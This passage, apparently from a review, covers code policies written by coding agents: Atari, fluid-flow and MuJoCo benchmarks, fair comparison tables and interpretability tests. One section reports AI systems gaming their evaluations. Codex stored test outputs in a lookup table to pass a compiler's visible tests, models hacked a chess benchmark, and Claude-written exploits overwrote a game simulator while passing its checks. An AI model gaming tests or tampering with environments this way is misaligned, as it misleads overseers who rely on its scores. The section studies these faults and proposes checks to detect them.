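Weng gave Codex each of the 57 games in two forms, screen images and console memory, and repeated each search three times. This made 342 runs, each with a budget of 20 million frames. Nobody gave Codex hints during the runs, and the prompt banned neural networks and reading the games' source code.

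Atari games use very different scoring systems, so researchers convert each score A to a human-normalised score,

(A − R) / (H − R),

where R is the score of random play and H is a human reference score. For Breakout, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists R = 1.7 and H = 30.5. The maximum of 864 points therefore becomes 862.3 / 28.8, or about 30 times the human level. That one game would add 0.53 to an average over 57 games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that inflate averages in this way. Weng uses the median, which a single extreme game barely affects.

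| Median human-normalised score | Codex's programs | OpenAI Baselines PPO | CleanRL PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen images, about 10 million steps | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Final comparison, better input for each game | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Best single run for each game | 1.18 | not given | not given |

The two PPO baselines come from *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), a public collection of training records. *EnvPool* (2022) reports that CleanRL's implementation closely matches OpenAI's in details and performance. Yet the two baselines' final scores differ by 0.18, more than either differs from Codex's 0.83. This suggests that the programs and PPO ended up roughly level, especially since Codex's score comes from the better of two inputs, chosen after the results were known.

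Results differed greatly between games, which the medians don't show. Codex's programs and PPO both far exceeded the human reference in Breakout, Krull, Double Dunk, Boxing and Demon Attack. The programs did relatively well in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. The type of game doesn't predict the winner, since Centipede and Assault are both shooting games.

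The score of 1.18 is not comparable with the PPO figures because it uses the best of six runs in each game, whereas neural studies normally average their runs. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, averages five runs, each scored by its average return over the last tenth of training. If a game's six runs varied around an average of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30 (numbers invented to match), the best of the six would average 1.18 by luck alone. A builder may well deploy the best of six programs, but a fair comparison would also use the best of six PPO runs.

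Weng's evidence is stronger for early progress. After about a million steps, the programs that read the screen had a median of 0.32, clearly above PPO's. The step counts may understate this advantage, because Codex chose an action on every frame, whereas neural Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames. *NASDAQ* (2026), for example, equates 100,000 of its agent's steps with 400,000 in the original game. If the PPO baselines follow the same convention, PPO trained on four times as much play for the same number of steps.

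However, PPO is a weak baseline for sample efficiency. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes a neural agent that learns a model of the game and reaches a median score of 0.71 on 26 games after 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames. Codex's programs scored 0.32 after a million frames. The sets of games differ, so this doesn't prove that the neural agent learns faster. Still, beating PPO's early scores doesn't show that programs need less experience than neural agents in general.

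### Thirteen fluid flows

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* compares programs written by coding agents with three neural methods (PPO, SAC and TD3) on tasks such as reducing the drag on a cylinder and calming waves in a falling film of liquid. The coding agents and the neural methods received the same number of simulation steps, and steps spent on abandoned programs counted in full. The coding agents were not allowed to copy the simulator to look ahead. Compared with the best of the three neural methods, the programs did better on eight tasks, equally well on two and worse on three.

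One of the clearest wins was in a turbulent channel, where the program reduced drag by almost 40% and the best neural policy by about 30%. At each point on the two walls, the program combines the flow speed along the wall, u, with the speed away from it, v:

signal = 0.211u − 0.264v

Both speeds have the average for that wall subtracted and are divided by their standard deviation. With u = 0.5 and v = 1, the signal is 0.106 − 0.264 = −0.158. The program then smooths the signals between neighbouring points, subtracts their average and limits the result to between −0.3 and 0.3. Having to produce many continuous commands is therefore not an obstacle in itself when one short rule can produce them all.

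The program lost to SAC on several tasks, including the cylinder with jets, where it scored −0.124 and SAC scored 0.0005 over the standard 80 steps. When the researchers ran the same policies for 400 steps, PPO became unstable soon after step 80, while the program and SAC remained stable. For systems that run for a long time, the longer test is more informative than the original scores.

Two of the 13 programs are open-loop policies, which follow a fixed schedule and ignore the flow. The one for mixing a fluid switches between two actions every 42 steps. It may work well from the standard starting state, but it cannot respond if the flow starts differently.

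The choice of language model made a large difference. On seven of the tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged a normalised score of 1.13, compared with 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. PromptPO also used Gemini 3 Pro, so its weak results may be partly due to the model.

### Why one ant walks and the other fails

PromptPO scored lower than neural agents on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. Weng's program for Ant averaged 6,006, which Weng describes as within the range of common reinforcement-learning results. The way Codex reached that score explains the apparent contradiction.

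Its first program made the legs swing rhythmically. A wave set a target angle for each joint, and the command was the difference between the target and actual angles, multiplied by a fixed gain. With a target of 0.4 radians, an actual angle of 0.1 and a gain of 2 (invented numbers), the command is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This lets the model reason about leg positions instead of torques. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill likewise suggest redefining the actions when a task is hard to reason about in words.

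| Main change to the Ant program | Return | Environment steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right legs swing in opposite phase | 2,292 | 5,000 |
| Correct the heading and retune | 2,858 | 20,000 |
| Use a more complex leg rhythm | 3,162 | 50,000 |
| Plan 6 steps ahead with 32 candidates | 3,636 | 62,000 |
| Plan 8 steps ahead with 48 candidates | 3,965 | 67,000 |
| Retune the planner and reuse the previous plan | 5,165 | 85,000 |
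| Faster gait and larger corrections | 5,759 | 95,000 |
| Adapt the gait to the robot's speed | 6,146 | 106,300 |

Some of these returns, including 6,146, come from a single episode. Over five episodes, the final program's worst return was 5,777.

The gait rules levelled off at around 3,100, and a broad search over their constants did not reliably help. Codex then added a planner that uses a local copy of the MuJoCo simulator. At every step, the planner tries dozens of small corrections to the gait in this copy and carries out only the first action of the sequence that scores best. It then observes the real environment and plans again, starting from the rest of that sequence.

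The two studies' results for written rules are largely consistent. Codex's gait had a return of 3,162, so it would also have scored below a neural agent that reaches 6,000. The planner supplied most of the remaining return. The studies also differ in the language model, its tools and the feedback it received, so comparing them cannot show how much each of these contributed.

The total of 106,300 steps leaves out those the planner runs in a copy of the simulator. Planning 8 steps ahead with 48 candidates takes 8 × 48 = 384 simulated steps for every real one, or 384,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps. If every real step after the gait stage used even the smallest planner, which takes 192 simulated steps, the search ran about 11 million simulated steps.

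Look-ahead in a copied simulator also changes the task. The program can test an action before taking it, in a simulator that closely matches the real environment, while PPO and SAC have to learn from the actions they take. On a physical robot, the copy would be only approximate, and the program would need to finish its simulations before the next command was due. A fairer comparison would be with a planner that has the same simulator, or with a neural agent that has to learn its own model before planning with it, like the one *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026) develops for continuous control. The flow-control study avoided this problem by banning look-ahead in a copied simulator.

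Codex's score of 11,837 on HalfCheetah raises the same issue, because it also relied on planning. Comparing it with PPO would make it look even better than it is. In *Mujoco Demo*, a report on an older version of the task, TD3 did best, while PPO reached a return of only about 1,700, with the robot moving along on its head.

The idea of a rhythmic gait was also available before Codex began. By May 2024, araffin had published a short program that uses one, *Minimal implementation to solve the HalfCheetah env using open-loop oscillators*. Codex may therefore not have had to discover the gait from its 5,000 steps of experience, although nobody has shown that it copied the program, and the planner is a substantial addition.

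### What a fair table needs

A builder should put the following information beside the returns, for both the program and the neural agent:

- **Environment steps.** The count should include failed attempts, tuning runs and any steps inside a planner's simulator. It should also say whether a step is one frame or one action repeated over several frames.
- **Model tokens and money.** Guo and colleagues point out that simulated steps are cheap, so the real cost of their search lies in calls to the language model. Running more agents in parallel can save time, but in *ENPIRE* (2026), a study of coding agents that improve robot policies, token use grew faster than the number of agents. For neural agents, the matching figure is processor time, which *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* gives in GPU-hours next to its scores.
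- **Decision time.** The few microseconds that Ahmed and colleagues measured apply to simple programs, and a program that plans may take far longer. If the language model plays directly, the returns may suffer as well as the speed. In *AtariBench* (2026), neural agents trained for one game each ranked first in 14 of 16 games against vision-language models that played directly.
- **Prior exposure.** The table should say whether the task, its source code or a solution was public before the model's training data ended. New random environments are a better test than a ban on internet search, because PromptPO reproduced a published maze layout from memory.
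- **Seeds.** The number of independent searches matters as well as the number of test episodes. A hundred test episodes show how good one program is, but not whether another search would find one as good.
- **Average and worst case.** Two policies with the same average return can differ greatly in their worst episode, so the table should give both figures.

The flow-control study comes closest to meeting these requirements. Its table would look like this:

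| | Programs from coding agents | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Return on 13 tasks | Higher on 8, equal on 2, lower on 3 | Best of PPO, SAC and TD3 on each task |
| Simulation steps | Same total budget | Same total budget |
| Tokens and money | $11.90 per task on average with Codex | No tokens; training cost not given |
| Decision time | Not given | Not given |
| Prior exposure | Likely, since the tasks are public | None; training starts from random weights |
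| Seeds | Fixed seeds in the search, new ones for validation | Public baselines that the researchers reran |
| Worst case | Stable for 400 steps on the cylinder task | SAC stable for 400 steps, PPO not |

On the falling-film task, Codex used 21.3 million tokens and cost $13.95. About 98% of the tokens were cached input (text the model had already processed), which providers charge less for. Fable 5 cost $5.42 on the same task. Both approaches had the same simulation budget, so tokens are an extra cost that a builder would have to weigh against the processor time needed to train a network. The study does not price that time, so its results don't show which approach is cheaper overall.

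It is harder to tell how much prior exposure helped the coding agents. Researchers had published neural controllers for the cylinder task in 2019, and the coding agents received source code along with the environments, so they may have known or read a good deal about the physics. The neural agents had to learn everything from the simulation. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill defend this kind of unequal comparison because a builder can choose a model that already knows something about the task. But an advantage from published knowledge may disappear on a private system that nobody has written about.

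Tests on modified tasks give some evidence here. The cylinder program scored −0.62 when the researchers ran it unaltered on a more difficult flow, and 0.24 after further search. For the falling film, they went from five jets to ten. Codex kept the program's structure and changed a few constants, such as shortening a delay from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 episodes, the new version beat the best neural policy. The agent still had the old program and its search records, so these tests show that a program can be adapted, but not that the model could have found one without prior knowledge.

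None of the three studies includes the option of hiring a programmer. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Weng's method to 12 games from a university programming competition, with 1,920 programs from past contestants as opponents. Each run could use 128 matches against chosen opponents and 16 evaluations against all the opponents. The results are medians of three runs.

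Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six of the 12 games, and none of the seven coding agents came first in the other six. Coding agents came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. In LOTA, a game in which heroes fight along lanes, the best coding agent finished 15th.

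## Checking policy code for exploits and memorised answers

A program can earn a high return through behaviour its designer did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. It may also contain hard-coded answers that work only for one level, random seed or version of the environment. A program with enough access can change the environment instead of acting within it. These faults look alike in a table of returns, but each needs a different check.

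### A reward that pays for not falling

The Humanoid task is to make a simulated two-legged robot move forwards. In the MuJoCo experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, a language model wrote the features and a numerical search set the weights. The Humanoid program had a return of 472.92, but its median displacement was −0.44 metres, so the robot typically ended up slightly behind its starting point.

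The reward includes a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen. This bonus came to 512 points, more than the whole return, so the rest of the reward added up to about −39 points. If the task used its standard bonus of 5 points per step, the robot stayed up for only about 100 of a possible 1,000 steps.

Hopper and Walker2d have a similar bonus for staying upright, and their programs moved only 1.46 and 3.12 metres in 1,000 steps. The program for HalfCheetah, which has no such bonus, moved 213 metres. At the standard 1 point per step, about 1,000 of the Hopper program's 1,155 points came from staying upright.

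Humanoid still counts as one of the nine tasks where these programs beat two systems that plan with a simulation written by a language model. Those systems scored 154 and 299 on it, and a gap of that size may only mean that one robot fell later than another.

The numerical search adjusted the weights to raise the return, and delaying a fall raised it. The fault is in the reward, so reading the program would not reveal it. No language model cheated, and PPO could learn the same behaviour from the same reward. A builder can find the fault by recording the distance covered next to the return, or by listing each part of the reward separately.

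### A route that works on one seed

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long series of well-timed moves before earning any points. One of the unattended Codex runs in *Learning Beyond Gradients* scored 400 points. Its program is essentially an open-loop policy that works through 86 macro-actions, which are fixed pieces of a route, in 1,769 steps.

This can work because the run used one seed, 10001, and switched off sticky actions, an option that makes the console sometimes repeat the previous command instead of carrying out the new one. With a fixed start and no random repeats, the same commands always produce the same frames, so a search can keep the part of a route that works and try different endings. The prompt banned reading the game's source code or hidden state, but a policy can follow a memorised route without reading either.

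Researchers commonly set the chance of a repeat to 25%. If we assume for simplicity that each macro-action holds down one command, the program changes command 85 times, and about 21 of those changes would take effect at least one frame late. A late jump can miss its platform, and the program would still carry on with the rest of the route.

Weng calls the run a boundary case and warns against treating it as a general policy for the game. But all 342 runs in the 57-game comparison had sticky actions switched off, so other scores may also depend on the games being predictable. Early versions of the VizDoom shooting program also tried hard-coding, using the map and special branches for particular seeds, but the final version has neither.

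### A maze from the documentation

In Point Maze, a policy pushes a ball through a maze and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. The observations contain the ball's position and velocity, the goal's position and whether the ball has reached it, but not the walls. The policy is supposed to find its way by exploring.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used a language model to help search the programs generated by PromptPO for published solutions and privileged information. They found that one contained the layout of the standard large maze, which is in the public documentation. The language model that wrote the program had reproduced it without internet access. They then replaced the maze with a new one of 10 by 9 cells for their experiments.

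The recalled layout was correct, and it might be useful to someone who needs a controller for that exact maze. Relying on it is a fault in a test of exploration, because success would give no reason to expect success in an unpublished maze. General knowledge, such as how to write a proportional controller, is different because it still helps when the layout changes.

### Programs that change the game

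Gallego's programs for Cleanup, the game with the polluted river, receive the live simulator, so they could change it. The automatic check on each program cannot tell whether the program reads a value or overwrites it, and nothing checks whether the game's state has changed between the call to the program and the next step.

To test this weakness, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find exploits, and it produced five. Some altered the state of the players, and others altered how the river and orchard behaved. All five passed the automatic check and the 50-step trial run. In the test, one agent ran the exploit, and the other nine ran either a simple apple-collecting program or an optimised one that also cleaned the river. These are the returns of the exploiting agent:

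| What the exploit changes | With nine simple agents | With nine optimised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary play) | 17 | 104 |
| The agent's own position | 34 | 1,000 |
| Whether rivals can play | 103 | 103 |
| Pollution | 765 | 765 |
| The supply of apples | 999 | 999 |
| A combination | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The largest gain is 59-fold, or one apple per step. An agent that changes its own position gains little when few apples grow, but a great deal when other agents keep the river clean. Disabling the agents that clean gains it nothing, because it is then left alone with a polluted river.

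Some exploits also improved the social metrics. Changing the supply of apples benefits everyone, and with simple agents it raised the group's efficiency to 5.99, compared with an average of 2.75 for the best ordinary method. Judged by these metrics, the cheating would have looked like unusually good performance.

Gallego found no evidence of tampering in the ordinary runs, but there were only 24 runs with revisions, each with three rounds. Even if all tampering would have been detected, finding none in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The ordinary runs also used other models.

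### How often models game tests without being asked

The best measurements of unprompted gaming come from software tasks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programs to write, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features and add no new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables and group rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure of gaming is

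gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. For Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the search method. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

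In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up answers in this table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search ranked programs by their score on the visible tests, so it selected the lookup table.

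Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked on their own but failed when combined, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, although an agent that didn't finish the work but wasn't trying to cheat would produce the same gap between visible and hidden test scores. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap for the compiler by 25 points.

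*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its user would not want. In two of them, the model is given a programming problem in which one test has the wrong expected answer, so an honest solution cannot pass every test. In another, the model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and the scoring script checks only the length and format of each summary. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then made up a summary of the missing article.

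All the frontier models tested exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. These models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

The study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The training raised the exploit rate by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a hypothetical rate of 10% would become 13% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability may explain part of this, since before the training some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them.

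Telling models not to use the particular exploit made nearly all of them use it less often, but the effect was smaller on the programming problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that builders usually don't know in advance which exploits to forbid.

Models have also tampered with games. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) instructed models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the benchmark without any suggestion to do so. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this only after being told that normal play would not work.

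### From software tests to policies

Policy searches, like these software tasks, use an automatic score to select programs. The compiler case could therefore recur wherever a builder keeps the program with the highest return and nobody reads its code.

However, the rates probably do not apply directly to policy code. Most of the policies described so far have at most a few hundred lines, and in *SpecBench* the gap was at most 21 points for tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines. A table of answers is also harder to build for a game with random starts, because the policy keeps reaching states that are not in the table. The Montezuma route shows that a fully predictable game lacks this protection.

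The closest parallel is in an earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix. Coding agents revised algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing, using scores on a limited set of cases. In 46.8% of these attempts, the visible score rose but the score on the full hidden set did not. Repeatedly selecting algorithms by their scores on the same few cases is enough to cause this, even if the model writes no code to game the scoring. The same happens when policies are selected because they won on lucky seeds.

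A set of tests can also omit an entire type of situation. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used in its development had contained only valid programs. Similarly, a robot policy could fail to stop when it should if stopping was never the right action during training.

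None of these studies measures how often models write gamed policies, and a builder cannot assume that the rate is low.

### Five checks, in order

The first three checks below can run automatically on every program. The last two require more reading, so it makes sense to apply them to the few programs a builder might use.

1. Give the program copies of the observations instead of the live environment. It can still plan a path on a copied map, but its changes to the copy do not affect the game. Copying the whole simulator is less safe, because the copy may include the random number generator and so allow the program to predict chance events. Gallego also mentions running the program in a separate process and comparing a fingerprint of the game's state before and after each call. This check misses weak rewards, memorised routes and recalled answers, because none of them requires access to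 the simulator.

2. Test on seeds that the search never used, with sticky actions switched on if the environment has them. To check that the seeds matter, play the same fixed series of commands under several of them. If the results are identical, ten seeds are no better than one. Rare faults can still escape, since one that appears on 5% of seeds has a 36% chance of not showing up in 20 test episodes. The check also misses a recalled maze, whose walls are the same under every seed, and a weak reward.

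3. Change the physics and the layout by moving walls, shifting the starting point, or altering speeds and gravity. A stored map or route will usually fail. An honest program may fail too, so the builder should refit its constants before drawing a conclusion. Even then the result can mislead, since refitting could not rescue the Flappy Bird controllers of Ahmed and colleagues from reversed gravity, although they were not memorised routes. This check misses tampering that works under any physics, and rewards that pay for standing still in any layout.

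4. Look for constants that nobody can explain. For every number and list in the program, find out whether it came from the task description, a recording of play or a numerical search. Step counts, seeds, absolute positions and long lists deserve the most attention. This check misses faults that involve no unusual constants, such as a program that overwrites part of the game. It also raises false alarms, because none of the 84 fitted weights in the HalfCheetah program has an individual explanation.

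5. Replay the episodes with the highest returns, find the steps that earned the most, and read the code that chose those actions. An agent that gains an apple on every step of Cleanup would stand out, as would a robot that collects points without moving forwards. The check misses harmful behaviour that does not affect the score, and exploits that look like skill.

These invented lines show two things to look for in the fourth check:

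```python
WALLS = ["1111111111", "1000100001", ...]   # the observations contain no walls
ROUTE = [("right", 23), ("jump", 9), ...]   # each command and how long to hold it

def policy(obs, t):
    return command_at(ROUTE, t)             # never uses obs
```

The builder can also test for such a route automatically by running the program again with observations recorded in a different episode. If the program returns exactly the same commands, its commands do not depend on the observations.

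### What readable source adds

Supporters of code policies argue that exploits are visible in the source, and this is true of several of the cases above. A reader who finds a branch for one seed, a stored maze, a table of answers or a line that overwrites the game's state can see what it does. A neural network can also memorise a route, but a reader couldn't tell this from any single weight.

However, a policy written as code may be able to edit the simulator, which a neural policy normally cannot do. Gallego notes that standard reinforcement learning does not have this vulnerability, because a neural policy only returns an action, which the environment then carries out. The first check removes most of this risk, and a builder should not rely on reading the source instead.

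Someone also has to read the code for its readability to help. Anyone who opened the 2,900-line compiler would probably have seen what it was, but the search used only its score. Nobody inspected intermediate results during the 342 Atari runs in *Learning Beyond Gradients*.

The reader also has to know what the designer intended. In the cheese game of Gumin and colleagues, for example, the winning policy's code clearly shows the mouse letting cheese pile up before collecting any. But the reader can't tell from the code alone whether this is a clever strategy or an exploit, because that depends on whether the designer wanted a high score or a believable mouse.

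A language model can read some of the code, as in the search that found the copied maze. Zhao and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how well this works. In one benchmark, language models were better than hidden tests at detecting reward hacking. In another, with 54 categories of exploit, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cases.

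## Testing whether people can read and edit the programs

People can find a hard-coded route or a line that overwrites the game only if they can follow the program. Most papers on code policies assert that people can follow the programs, without testing it. A builder can test this by giving the program to people who did not write it and asking them to do a task with it.

### Three tasks for readers

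The simplest test of simulatability is to have people read the program and predict its next action from a given observation. Anyone would guess that a lunar lander should brake when it falls fast, so the test needs states in which the sensible guess is wrong. Another group should answer the same questions after watching recordings of play, without seeing the code. If they do equally well, reading the code did not help people predict the actions. Recordings also allow a comparison with a neural policy, whose weights nobody can read.

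The builder can also test whether readers can find a planted fault. The builder reverses a comparison or deletes a branch, tells the readers what the policy should do, and records whether they find the fault, how long they take, and how many correct lines they mark as faulty.

The third task is to make a requested change, such as keeping the Pong paddle still while the ball moves away. Hidden tests should check both the new behaviour and everything that should have stayed the same.

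To compare a program written by a language model with one from an older synthesis method, the builder should choose two that earn similar returns on the same task. Different people should read each one, because anyone who has studied one Pong policy will read the next one faster. The readers should also resemble the people who will maintain the policy.

### What user studies have measured

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) describe nearly identical studies of interpretable policies that stand in for neural agents. In one task, participants see the policy and states from Atari games, and work out by hand which action the agent would take. In the other, they watch pairs of clips, one of the original agent and one of the interpretable policy, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. Only the first task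 tests whether people can read the policy, since the trust ratings depend on how the play looks and an unreadable policy could score well.

### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues developed a cheaper test that needs no human readers. Their LINT score (short for LLM-based interpretability) uses GPT-4 in three roles:

1. An explainer receives a program and a description of its language, and explains the program in plain words. It may mention numbers but must not use programming jargon or go through the code line by line.
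2. A verifier checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes another.
3. A reconstructor receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes five new programs.

For a set of n programs, the score is

LINT = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ B(πᵢ, πᵢⱼ′),

where πᵢ is an original program, πᵢⱼ′ is the j-th attempt to rebuild it, and B measures from 0 to 1 how similarly the two behave. The rules for the explainer are essential. Without them, it could dictate the weights of a neural network one by one, and the reconstructor could copy a program that nobody understands.

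Bashir and colleagues first tested LINT on ten programming problems in C, such as sorting a list and playing tic-tac-toe. For each problem, they compared an ordinary program with a winning entry from a contest for unreadable C code. GPT-4 rebuilt every ordinary program correctly and none of the contest entries, so the scores were 1.0 and 0.0. Such extreme examples don't show whether LINT can detect smaller differences.

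The harder test used policies for the strategy game MicroRTS. An automatic synthesizer wrote twenty of the policies in a DSL, and people wrote the other ten in Java. Bashir and colleagues made them harder to read by adding lines that have no effect. They then compared each original with its reconstruction in three ways: how often the two chose the same action, how often they got the same result against ten opponents, and how much they differed in the units they produced and resources they collected.

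| Programs | Same action | Same match result | Difference in units and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized, original | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.133 |
| Synthesized, 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 | 0.272 |
| Synthesized, 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 | 0.418 |
| Human-written, original | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Human-written, 38 useless lines | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Human-written, 71 useless lines | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
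| Another synthesized program, chosen at random | 0.733 | 0.615 | 0.418 |

All three measures got worse as the number of useless lines grew. With 23 useless lines, the reconstruction was no closer to the original than a randomly chosen program from the same set. The explanations did carry information, because GPT-4 reproduced only 42% of the match results when it wrote a program for the same map without an explanation.

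The human-written programs scored higher than the synthesized ones, which fits the idea that people write readable code. But GPT-4's training data probably contained far more Java than code in the DSL, and it may have included these Java programs, which came from a public collection on GitHub.

LINT's main weakness is that a program may be easy for a language model but hard for a person. Bashir and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who hopes to learn from the programs, and too little knowledge of an unusual DSL that its users read easily. A newer model could probably ignore the useless lines in a cluttered program, which would raise the program's score without making it easier for people to read. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model.

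The experiments also tested only clutter and extreme obfuscation, and they compared LINT with assumptions about readability rather than with people's performance. Bashir and colleagues still consider user studies the gold standard. They warn against using LINT as the objective of a search, because the explanations might then become coded instructions.

### Time and size as stand-ins for effort

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* measures the time a computer needs to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. It uses neither readers nor language models.

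Both measures depend on how the policy is stored. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turned neural agents into decision trees written as nested if-else statements in Python. Trees with 64 tests took an average of 79 microseconds per action as plain Python and 236 in a standard library's format. The later study therefore "unfolds" every policy before measuring it, rewriting it as Python that does one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements, however many parameters they had. Measurements of the unfolded policies led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations.

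One of the unfolded policies is for MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley:

```python
y0 =  0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1] + 0.575    # push left
y1 = -0.205*s[0] + 22.592*s[1] - 0.63     # do not push
y2 = -0.763*s[0] +  8.237*s[1] + 0.054    # push right
```

The car takes the action with the largest value. `s[0]` is its position and `s[1]` its velocity. (The comments are not in the original.) At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the values are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. At velocity −0.01 they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left.

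This policy is small and fast, and anyone with a calculator can predict its actions. But a reader has to try several inputs to notice the strategy, which is roughly to push in the direction the car is already moving. Renaming `s[1]` to `velocity` would help, but it wouldn't change the calculation and would make the file slightly larger. Running time and file size can be useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they don't measure how much names and comments help a reader.

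### Reading three real programs

A short program can still take work to read. Gumin and colleagues combined a coding agent with enumeration to find this policy for a character that has to get around walls to a goal:

```
(if (or (< 2.5 (x2 (raydist (dir self))))
        (< (distance self goal) (x2 (raydist (to goal)))))
    (goto goal)
    (go (maxDirection
          (* (raydist #0)
             (* (alignment #0 (to goal))
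                (alignment #0 (- (right (to goal)) (from goal))))))))
```

`raydist` is the distance to the first obstacle in a given direction. The first condition doubles the distance ahead and compares it with 2.5, so it tests whether the way is clear for more than 1.25 units. The doubling is needed because 2.5 is the only number in the DSL.

If neither condition holds, the character tries many directions, written `#0`, and takes the one with the highest product of three quantities. Understanding the third quantity takes some geometry. If `(from goal)` is the reverse of `(to goal)`, subtracting it is the same as adding `(to goal)`, and the result points 45 degrees to the right of the goal. The product therefore favors passing obstacles on the right, although no name or comment indicates this.

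The reader also needs the exact definition of `alignment`. If it is negative for directions that point away, as a cosine is, the product of two negative values is positive, so the character may turn away from the goal. The policy has no memory, though, so a reader who knows the definitions can work out any action from a single observation.

The evolved lunar lander of Guo and colleagues is easier to start reading. Its variables have conventional names, such as `vy` for vertical speed, and its comments divide the descent into three phases. These are the braking rules from the simplified version that they published:

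```python
if y > 0.6:                     # Phase 1: high altitude
    if vy < -1.0: return 2      # main engine
    ...                         # correct tilt
elif y > 0.2:                   # Phase 2: middle altitude
    if vy < -0.5: return 2
    ...                         # correct drift and tilt
# Phase 3: low altitude (y <= 0.2)
if vy < -0.2: return 2
...                             # correct position
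return 0                        # do nothing
```

Suppose the craft is level, directly above the pad, at a height of 0.8 and falling at 0.5. The program fires the main engine, because none of the phase 1 rules applies and no `else` restricts the last block, phase 3, to low altitude. A reader who relies on the comments will predict that the program does nothing, because the speed limit in phase 1 is 1.0. In this version, the limit for a level craft is 0.2 at every height, and the three-phase descent exists mostly in the comments. The full 59-line program has additional rules and may not have this fault. The excerpt is still a good prediction question, because it separates people who trace the code from people who rely on the comments.

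Hennes and colleagues' best Rock-Paper-Scissors program has about 340 lines, with descriptive names and many comments. Most of its functions are easy to understand on their own, but nobody could simulate the whole program by hand in reasonable time. It keeps 21 tables of counts and a score for each of its 32 predictors, so predicting its move in round 500 requires the results of the previous 499 rounds. It also breaks ties at random.

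The program's comments only partly explain its constants. After every round, the program multiplies each predictor's score by 0.985, and the comment beside this number mentions a longer memory. A more useful comment would add that old evidence loses half its weight in about 46 rounds, since 0.985⁴⁶ ≈ 0.5. Someone who wanted the program to discount old evidence faster could then choose a new value without guessing.

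### Comments that describe a different program

Guo and colleagues list two measures of interpretability: the number of lines and the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. They report only the number of lines, and their figures conflict. They write that a longer search shortened the program from 80 lines to 59, but their results table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search. A reader could not detect the missing `else` from either figure.

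Hennes and colleagues ask whether their programs are demonstrably more interpretable than neural policies. Their evidence is their own reading of the best programs, without any outside readers. That reading did explain some of the programs' behavior, such as why the poker program bluffs against an opponent who always folds. But a close comparison of the programs' comments with the code shows several mismatches.

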